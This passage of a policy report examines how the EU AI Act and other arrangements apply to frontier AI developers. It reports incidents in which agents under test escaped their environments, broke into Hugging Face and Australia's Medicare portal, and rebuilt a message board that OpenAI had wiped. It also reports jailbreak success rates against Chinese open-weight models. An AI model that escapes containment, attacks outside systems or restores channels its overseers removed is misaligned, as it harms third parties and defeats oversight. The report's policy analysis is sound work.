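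The safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September.

Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October that Virkkunen had named OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview as recipients of binding requests and said that several Chinese companies had received them too. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' reporting, the AI Office had judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient.

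Virkkunen described the requests to the scientific panel on 9 October, at a special meeting about models escaping control. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

Stanciuc, citing a Bloomberg report, dates the second round of questions to October. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

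The most likely sequence is therefore a general round in August and a more pointed one in October. It is less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were in the August round, because Virkkunen said some developers were left out.

Euractiv had reported by late August that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, so the Commission may already have had one account of it. Neither company is known to have refused to answer the later questions.

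In early December the Commission told Bloomberg that it was still assessing both companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January. Any fine could take much longer. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

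The companies' best defence is that the break-ins happened during research. Article 2(8) exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development".

The exemptions have a sensible purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic were measuring how well their models could hack, which the EU wants developers to do before release. If every accident in a safety test led to a fine, companies might run fewer tests or look less closely at the results.

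*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written before the incidents, reads the exemptions narrowly. Pistillo, who works at the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that the word "sole" in Article 2(6) rules out the exemption for any model that also has a commercial purpose. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, also distinguish scientific research from research aimed at a product, though the Act defines neither.

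Pistillo borrows a definition of scientific research from EU chemicals law, where it means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product research includes scaling up a factory process. By analogy, training a small model to study deception would be scientific research, but using a model to build the next commercial one would not. Courts don't have to follow this analogy, but it seems particularly awkward for OpenAI, because a test is hardly under controlled conditions if its agents can reach the internet.

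Apollo Research argues that the exemption in Article 2(8) covers only the period before any deployment, including internal deployment. Under this reading, a developer would lose the exemption once its staff began using the model for ordinary work.

This argument may not apply to a system that only staff in San Francisco use, because the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use "in the Union". The Act's recitals, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, suggest that models with systemic risk should be covered even when they are used only internally. However, recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

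The exemption in Article 2(8) also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which doesn't describe an agent escaping a simulated environment, even if it then attacks a real company.

The Commission could avoid most of these problems by arguing that the incidents are evidence of poor risk management for models that the companies were already selling in the EU. Stanciuc reports a similar theory from people familiar with the inquiries.

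The exemption for testing before release would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models being tested, if it was already on the European market. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks also applies throughout a model's life, and Lexis+ notes that the Commission accepts in its guidance that some duties concern the development stage. Under this theory, the offence would be taking weak precautions, and OpenAI's decision to resume its tests after several warnings would be good evidence of it.

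OpenAI could reply that the version being tested lacked the safeguards its customers get, so the attack is weak evidence of the risk to Europeans. It could also question whether the risk was "at Union level". Hugging Face is based in New York but has an office in Paris and many European users, which may be why the Commission asked where the incidents had affected the EU.

Timing is another problem for the Commission. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the break-ins happened between April and July 2026, before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August. EU law generally forbids penalties heavier than those in force at the time of an offence. The companies could therefore argue that they cannot be fined for the break-ins, even if the Act covers such incidents. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that the same weaknesses continued after 2 August,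 or that a company had given misleading answers to its requests.

The Commission's case looks strongest for a model on sale in Europe with failures that lasted into August. It looks weaker for the research models, and weakest for the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, because that agent was an internal model and harmed nobody in the EU.

### If a foreign developer refuses to cooperate

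The Commission cannot send officials into OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and an American court is unlikely to help it collect fines. It has to rely on what a company has in Europe.

A foreign developer must have an authorised representative in the EU. The representative helps the AI Office get information but cannot be fined for the developer's offences, because Article 101 allows fines only on providers. If the representative resigns because the developer is breaking the rules, the developer must appoint another to stay in the market lawfully.

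The EU can collect a fine more easily from a developer with assets in Europe. Under the EU treaties, national authorities can enforce a Commission fine much like a court judgment, by seizing property or money in bank accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic both have Irish subsidiaries that contract with European customers, so authorities could reach the revenue from those contracts. A developer can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce a fine, which delays payment, but by doing so it accepts the court's authority.

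The threat of losing customers can work even faster. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after giving users more information about how it used their data and a way to object to that use. It made these changes to get its Italian users back, not because of the fine the authority later imposed.

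However, market restrictions are an odd remedy for accidents in a developer's own tests. If the Commission had banned GPT-5.6 Sol from Europe in early July, OpenAI could still have run the California test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A ban would have made unsafe testing more expensive, but only an order to change how OpenAI contains its agents would have addressed the danger directly.

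### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company with little to lose in Europe, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells a search engine for them, mainly to police. Several European authorities found that it had broken data protection law.

| Authority | Fine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Italy (2022) | €20 million | No known payment |
| Greece (2022) | €20 million | No known payment |
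| France (2022 and 2023) | €20 million, then €5.2 million for ignoring the order | No known payment |
| Netherlands (2024) | €30.5 million | No known payment; Clearview did not object in time and lost its right to appeal |
| United Kingdom (2022) | £7.5 million | A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023; a higher tribunal sent the case back in 2025 |

The fines within the EU add up to €95.7 million. Clearview said that it had no office or customers in the EU, that EU data protection law did not apply to it, and that the Dutch decision was unenforceable. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, accused Clearview of ignoring the EU authorities and filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. Criminal charges could at least make it risky for the managers to travel to Europe.

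Clearview took US courts more seriously. In 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement of privacy claims that gave the people affected a 23% stake in the company, a stake then worth about $52 million. The claims were similar to the European ones, but a US court could seize Clearview's assets.

European authorities had more success acting against Clearview's users within their jurisdiction. In 2021, Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) for using Clearview unlawfully. Action against customers can close a market to a company even if the company never pays a fine.

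Unlike Clearview, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have offices, staff and paying customers in the EU, so they would probably pay a fine if they lost their appeals. The Clearview case is a better guide to a smaller developer that sells nothing in Europe, or to one that decides to leave.

### A small office for a large job

The AI Office had 140 staff in June 2026, 40 of them working on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about two people for each of the roughly 18 models estimated to have exceeded the Act's computing threshold in May.

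A small team can read a lot of documents, but testing a frontier model takes specialists, computing power and weeks of work. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run evaluations and can keep a standing list of them. It also has a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

The Commission may have difficulty finding outside experts who are both experienced and independent of the industry. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. But the most experienced private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, got much of their experience by working with the developers.

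In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell ask the EU to follow up its information requests with its stronger powers, up to removing models from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

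Tips from insiders could partly make up for the AI Office's small size. Mätzler notes that the office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, and an employee may know about an ignored warning long before it appears in any report. But many of the best-informed employees work in California, where S.B. 53 does not protect employees who report to a foreign regulator.

The office has been cautious so far. Before August its approach was "very cooperative", in Mätzler's words, and it started with simple requests for information. Caution may be wise while its powers are untested, since losing its first case in court would weaken every later one. But it also means developers still don't know how the Commission will use its stronger powers.

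### Opposition from Washington

For years, the US government has opposed European rules for American technology companies. In April 2025 its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries with digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies.

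The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025. Later that month the US trade representative named European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in return. The State Department then barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped create the Digital Services Act.

The Commission had imposed that fine despite earlier American threats, so such pressure does not necessarily stop European enforcement, though it could still affect when the Commission acts and how much it demands. Officials considering a fine on OpenAI know that the United States could retaliate against European carmakers or against them personally. The AI Act does not mention these risks, which are one reason its maximum fine is a poor guide to what a developer will pay.

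*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has acknowledged Washington's opposition to international AI regulation, which it thinks would harm innovation. She has promised to keep enforcing the EU's rules anyway. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement, hoping that a weakened Trump would make one more likely. Congress can hold hearings and pass laws, but the president still controls visas and much of trade policy.

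American officials could also obstruct an EU evaluation directly, much as they reportedly held up British testing in September. If the Commission demanded an American company's model parameters, the US government might use export controls to forbid the company to hand them over. The company would then face a European fine for refusing and American penalties for complying. Most companies would probably obey their home government.

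### Delaying or withholding products

Developers can avoid many of these problems by keeping a model out of the EU. They have often delayed products there, usually because of privacy or competition law. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU in February 2025, almost three months after its American release. In 2025, Meta went further and excluded people and companies based in the EU from the licence for its Llama 4 models.

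Delaying a model's EU release gives developers some bargaining power, because European businesses don't want to fall behind competitors who have the newest tools. Leaving the EU market altogether would cost a developer much more, because it would give up its European revenue and might lose multinational customers who prefer a supplier they can use in all their offices. This suggests that developers will mostly threaten to delay individual models and will comply for the ones they want to sell.

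The Commission sometimes wants a delay. In the interview reported by Inside IT, Virkkunen said that a company should not put a system on the market if it considers the system very dangerous. But European hospitals and banks could still face attacks from a model that is kept out of Europe, and their own defenders would not be allowed to use it.

European authorities would then depend on the developer's goodwill to examine the model. By June 2026, Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, though the Commission could not yet compel access to any model.

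## Developers and models outside the arrangements

The same few American companies appear in nearly every arrangement for overseeing frontier AI, but Chinese developers have joined very few. Two kinds of model are also hard to oversee no matter who makes them: open-weight models, which developers cannot recall, and models that a company uses only internally.

### Which developers are covered

In the table, a date in brackets is the latest date on which the entry is known to be correct. Other dates show when a company joined or signed, or when a law took effect.

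| Developer | Seoul commitments | Frontier Model Forum | EU code of practice | Access agreements | Binding home law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2024 | July 2023 | Whole code (September 2026) | US, August 2024; UK, 2025 | California S.B. 53, January 2026 |
| Anthropic | May 2024 | July 2023 | Whole code (September 2026) | US, August 2024; UK, 2025 | S.B. 53, January 2026 |
| Google | May 2024 | July 2023 | Whole code (September 2026) | UK, 2025; US, May 2026 | S.B. 53, January 2026 |
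| Microsoft | May 2024 | July 2023 | Whole code (September 2026) | US, May 2026; UK, 2026 | S.B. 53, January 2026 |
| Meta | May 2024 | May 2024 | Refused, July 2025 | None known (December 2026) | S.B. 53, January 2026 |
| xAI | May 2024 | No (May 2026) | Safety chapter only (September 2026) | US, May 2026 | S.B. 53, January 2026 |
| Mistral AI | May 2024, but no framework (December 2025) | No (May 2026) | Whole code (September 2026) | None known (December 2026) | EU AI Act, August 2025 |
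| Zhipu | May 2024, but no framework (December 2025) | No (May 2026) | No (September 2026) | None known (December 2026) | Chinese rules on generative AI, August 2023 |
| Alibaba | No (February 2025) | No (May 2026) | No (September 2026) | None known (December 2026) | Chinese rules, August 2023 |
| DeepSeek | No (February 2025) | No (May 2026) | No (September 2026) | None known (December 2026) | Chinese rules, August 2023 |

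OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have an entry in every column, while Alibaba and DeepSeek have one only for Chinese law. Each new arrangement has mostly applied to companies that earlier ones already covered. S.B. 53 applies only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Companies rarely publish their totals, so outsiders cannot always tell which ones the law covers.

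The EU AI Act also covers any of these developers that offers a model in Europe, and the European Commission has sent binding questions to several Chinese companies. But the Act's heaviest duties start at 10^25 training operations, and an efficient developer can stay below that. A common estimate of a model's training operations is six times the number of parameters it uses at a time, multiplied by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, its model of December 2024. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The Commission can still designate such a model as subject to the heaviest duties if it judges the model capable enough.

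### What Chinese developers have promised

Three Chinese developers, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed the Seoul commitments. Alibaba, which backs MiniMax, did not (MLex, 2025). The commitments direct sensitive details to a company's home government, which the text in AGORA defines by where the company has its headquarters. So even if Zhipu kept all its commitments, it would share those details with the Chinese government rather than the British or American government.

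In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese body with close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more about their models and support research on frontier safety. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they did not promise to set risk thresholds or to withhold a model that exceeded them.

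China's binding rules are stricter than California's in one respect, because officials can delay a launch. Since August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the public in mainland China has had to pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. The technical standard for these assessments requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. But the standard mostly concerns content, such as political subversion, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they do little to protect people abroad who download a Chinese model or are targeted with one.

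### Testing a Chinese model without permission

A foreign institute can test an open-weight model without an agreement. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American center CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on servers it controlled, so Zhipu could not log the questions. CAISI reproduced two of Zhipu's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly.

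One of the hacking tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It scores points for up to 16 milestones, from crashing the software to running any code the attacker wants.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
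|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 57.2% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 65.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| Rewriting software in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% | 90.9% | 95.5% |

GLM-5.2 was level with the American models on science questions but far behind them on building attacks, so a developer that chose its own tests could make the gap look large or small. To get an overall figure, CAISI uses a statistical method from school examinations, described in its earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then finds the older American model closest in ability.

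DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI found a gap of about eight months, using tests it had chosen in advance, some of them unpublished. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, so its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

GLM-5.2 was closer, matching GPT-5.2, a model six months older, in overall ability and Claude Opus 4.6, four months older, in hacking. CAISI is an American body with a mandate to compare American AI with foreign AI, so similar results from British testers make its findings more credible. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind in simulated attacks on whole networks.

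GLM-5.2's safeguards were inconsistent. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used published jailbreaks, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. CAISI tested the model with its refusal training intact, so someone who removed that training could get at least this much help from it.

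Institutes can also test a model through the developer's online service, but they learn less that way. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the date by which the Chinese company Moonshot planned to release the model's weights. They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Neither method reveals what data a developer used or what unreleased models it has.

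All four evaluations of individual models that NIST lists for 2026 cover Chinese models. CAISI has stopped publishing its safety findings on American models, so the public can now read more official findings about Zhipu's safeguards than about OpenAI's.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Open weights make a model easier to check but much harder to correct. If OpenAI discovers a fault in ChatGPT, it can change the model for everyone, ban a user or withdraw the model. UK AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases a model's weights. Anyone can keep a copy, pass it on, run it where nobody is monitoring, and train away its refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, at a few thousand dollars of computing.

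Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

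Zhipu had reason to be careful. It admits in the model's documentation, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and that the model scores more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of building attacks. All the gains came from training the same base model further. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran its own tests and also found that the ability had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

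Two weeks do not seem to have been enough. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude with its safeguards on, though this contrast deserves some caution because Anthropic competes with Zhipu and published the comparison itself. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for a month, so Zhipu could release a safer version but could not recall the first one.

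Modified versions of a model also make oversight harder, because any of them may behave differently from the version an institute tested. Developers had built more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face, according to longform.social's account of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026).

The House committee cites public reports that an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. If that model was a private copy, DeepSeek could not have switched it off, even on the South Korean government's orders.

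### Who still has duties after an open release

| Who | Duties that can still apply | What they can correct |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer | In the EU, a copyright policy and a summary of training content, plus the full duties if the model poses systemic risk; in California, S.B. 53 above 10^26 operations | Future versions and its own online service |
| A company that modifies the model | In the EU, a provider's duties if the modification is large enough | Its own version |
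| A platform that hosts the files | Mainly general laws on illegal content | The copy on its site |
| A company that builds a product on the model | Data protection and consumer law; in the EU, the AI Act's rules on AI products | Its own product |
| A person with a private copy | Criminal law and other general laws | Only that copy |

The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. This avoids burdening every small business that adapts a model. But removing safeguards takes far less computation than that, so someone who removes them would not normally take on a provider's duties.

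A foreign developer of an open-source model does not need a representative in the EU unless the model poses systemic risk. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its licence, the duties pass to whoever builds the model into a product and sells it there. European officials then have a local company to question, but it may know little about how the developer trained the model.

### American companies that use Chinese models

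The report by the House committee and the House Select Committee on China gives an idea of how far Chinese models have spread. The committees' Republican chairmen published it on 20 November 2026 after questioning Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

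IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. Each day, one assists in about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months.

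Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had not paid them. Airbnb therefore has no contract that would let it demand a repair, and if Alibaba found a dangerous flaw in Qwen, it would probably have no duty to warn Airbnb. A regulator also cannot trace the models by following payments.

The chairmen compare Chinese models to the cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE that Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison exaggerates the risk to customers' data, which is much less likely to reach China if the model runs on American servers. It may also understate how hard Chinese models are to find, because officials can locate a radio mast but may not know that a product contains a renamed copy of Qwen.

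The committees want American companies to offer competitive open-weight models. That would bring more of the original developers under American law, but users could still remove the safeguards, and the developers could not recall copies.

### Models used only inside a company

Developers can use a model internally for months before they release it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. A company may also never release a model. OpenAI, for example, did not plan to release one of the models that attacked Hugging Face.

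California's S.B. 53 is the clearest attempt to cover this period. It requires a large developer's safety framework to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's controls. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

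These reports give a government regular information about models the public may never see, though the office cannot inspect the models to check it. A summary of catastrophic risks might also leave out an agent like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, because the break-in did far too little harm to count as catastrophic. New York will require similar reports from January 2027.

Other arrangements cover internal models less reliably. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks during training only "as appropriate", the EU AI Act has exemptions for research, and the access agreements focus on releases.

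Much of what outsiders know about the leading companies' unreleased models comes from accidents. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes one episode from a UN scientific panel's account of the OpenAI agents. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, and the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. Outsiders learned of this only after the attack on Hugging Face forced an investigation.

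Outside evaluators' regular access to models may improve. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them permanent access at the same level as its employees, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Evaluators could then monitor a model during development instead of receiving a copy shortly before launch. However, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that independent evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything.

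Less is known about unreleased models in China, where the rules on generative AI don't apply until a company offers its service to the public.

### Is it enough to cover the leading developers?

One view is that the arrangements cover most of the risk because they cover the companies that reach each new capability first. A danger that appears at OpenAI or Anthropic gives everyone else some warning. When Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build sophisticated attacks, it gave the model to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before comparable models were widely available.

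Overseeing security at the leading developers could also slow the developers behind them. The House committee reports that major Chinese developers used fake accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. If American companies detected this sooner, their lead might last longer.

The opposing view is that the lead is too short to rely on. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind since 2023. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure, also from Epoch AI, for GLM-5.3 on hacking.

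| Source of estimate | Models | What it measures | Gap behind leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmood, citing Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | Overall ability | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability; hacking | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
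| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Building attacks | About 5 months |

The estimates use different tests, so the differences between them do not show a trend. UK AISI did find a trend within its own results, where the gap on hacking had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The estimates all compare models that outsiders could test, so the gap between Chinese open-weight models and the best unreleased American models is probably wider.

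Chinese models can become more dangerous even if they stay equally far behind the best models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in a June report (CNAS (2026)) that governments should consider what these models can do as well as how far behind they are. A model six months behind was less worrying when the best models could barely hack. Now six months separate the first model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release from one that anybody can download.

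The followers' models are also cheaper to use. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in the attack, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

Close oversight of the leading AI companies protects against some dangers more than others. If a model escapes control during development, it will most likely happen first at one of these companies, so overseeing them would cover much of that risk. It would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because a criminal can use any model that is capable enough and has weak safeguards. Against misuse, overseeing the leading companies mainly gives hospitals, banks and governments a few months to repair their systems, which helps only if someone tells them what to prepare for.

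## How the arrangements strengthen or weaken one another

A warning about a dangerous model may have to pass from an industry body to a regulator, or from an American agency to an Australian one, before it reaches a hospital or bank that needs it. Political scientists have studied such links between institutions in other fields for over twenty years, and they disagree about whether many overlapping institutions work better than one.

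### What the theory predicts

*The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004), which defined the regime complex, examined who owns the genes of seeds and wild plants, a question that at least five sets of international agreements covered at once. Negotiators had to build new rules around those already in force. Governments also took their demands to whichever body suited them, a practice called forum shopping. Developing countries used the UN's food and agriculture agency, where they dominated, while the United States used trade talks, where it could offer access to its market in return for stronger patents.

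The resulting rules contradicted one another, mostly where agreements overlapped. Governments sometimes created a contradiction on purpose to force a change elsewhere. But they also found solutions through practice. Public seed banks gave samples to anyone, while a 1992 treaty gave each country rights over its own plants. After a decade of trying to combine the two approaches, governments agreed to share 35 food crops and 29 feed crops, with companies that profit from them paying into a common fund.

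Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, are more optimistic. They argue that separate institutions should be compared with the single treaty governments would accept, which may be weak, rather than with an ideal one. Separate institutions can suit different problems and change at different speeds. A single institution's procedures can also obstruct its purpose. Kazakhstan tried for over ten years to join the group of countries with emissions targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the UN's 1997 climate agreement, but the procedures kept it out.

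They also warn that separate institutions can block one another or allow a "race to the bottom". Their six tests of a regime complex are whether its rules fit together, work, are clear, will last and keep up with scientific knowledge, and whether anyone is accountable.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has both helped and harmed the climate. Keohane and Victor cite studies which found that it reduced greenhouse gases more than the Kyoto Protocol did, although that was not its purpose. But it also encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the planet. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) points out that governments took almost three decades to correct this.

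Cihon and colleagues applied this history to AI. They argued that a single global body would have more influence and would be cheaper to take part in, especially for poor countries and campaign groups. It would also be slow to create, hard to repair if badly designed, and easier for companies to capture because they would need to lobby only one place. They recommended leaving the choice open and monitoring whether the existing bodies conflict, coordinate and fill gaps without being told to.

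In *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2009) studied the voluntary standards that companies and campaign groups write when treaties fail to control international business. They think these standards can work if governments "orchestrate" them by attaching legal requirements or offering support such as funding and endorsement. They found that governments do too little of both.

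Support alone has limits. The UN's environment programme helped create the Global Reporting Initiative, which sets standards for companies' reports on their environmental and social effects. But *International regulation without international government* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010) notes that the initiative largely leaves checking the reports to others.

These theories suggest what to look for in AI.

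| Possible effect of overlap | What it would look like in AI |
|---|---|
| Rules spread | A law adopts a safeguard that companies have already tried |
| Gaps close | One authority covers a model or danger that another leaves out |
| Backup | One authority finds what a company failed to tell another |
| Forum shopping | A company or government moves an issue to the body that asks least |
| Duplication | Several bodies use scarce experts on the same work |
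| Diffused blame | After an accident, every body can say that it was someone else's job |

### Rules that moved from pledges into law

The arrangements strengthen one another most clearly when voluntary safety frameworks become legal duties. California, for example, can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. This is close to what Abbott and Snidal recommend, with private parties supplying the expertise and the state making the result binding.

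As Raustiala and Victor would expect, though, legislators also inherited the weaknesses of the companies' frameworks. The companies had always set their own thresholds, and they still do under both the EU code and S.B. 53.

The EU and California borrowed different parts of the Seoul commitments. The EU code includes the promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high, while California's S.B. 53 doesn't itself forbid the release of such a model. A developer that deleted this promise from its framework could therefore still comply with S.B. 53 while breaking the EU code.

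The overlap was useful when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, because the code's rule on unacceptable risk still applied to the company's models in Europe.

### When one authority makes up for another

California's investigation of OpenAI is the best evidence that one arrangement can make up for the gaps in another. According to the state's complaint, the investigation uncovered dozens of incidents that OpenAI had not made public. The European Commission similarly made binding requests when voluntarily provided documents were not enough.

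In both cases, the backup worked after the damage had occurred. The arrangements mostly depend on developers to notice problems, so a problem that a developer misses can escape all of them. Several arrangements that rely on the same company's monitoring therefore offer much less protection than the same number with independent monitoring. At least five arrangements applied to OpenAI when its agent broke into the Medicare portal, but no authority is known to have detected the break-in before OpenAI did.

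### From testers to regulators

Under the EU code, a developer's model report includes outside evaluators' findings, so these can reach a regulator. If UK AISI gave OpenAI a written report on a new model, OpenAI would probably have to pass it to the AI Office, unless national security law prevented this. The Commission could then use the findings to justify its own evaluation.

No regulator is publicly known to have ordered a change because of an institute's findings. The findings also reach the regulator through the developer, which makes this route weaker. If an institute gives its results orally or agrees to keep them secret, there is no report to forward. A direct agreement between UK AISI and the AI Office would be more reliable, but developers might then give UK AISI less access, because that access could help build a case against them.

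AI testers outside the EU's legal process face this problem because, unlike bank supervisors, they can't demand access. That is a reason to give them a right of access before asking them to share everything they find.

### One filing for several authorities

A developer can write one safety framework and use most of it in both California and the EU, but a single filing will not satisfy both authorities. Incident reports are harder to reuse because the deadlines and definitions differ.

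California can accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal standard, but it has few such reports to accept. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that neither CAISI nor the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, has the power to require AI incident reports.

Mehta proposes a common reporting form that each national authority would collect and recognise, much as bank supervisors in each country apply the Basel standards. The form would save companies some work, but it would help authorities more, because they could compare reports and notice when two developers had suffered similar failures.

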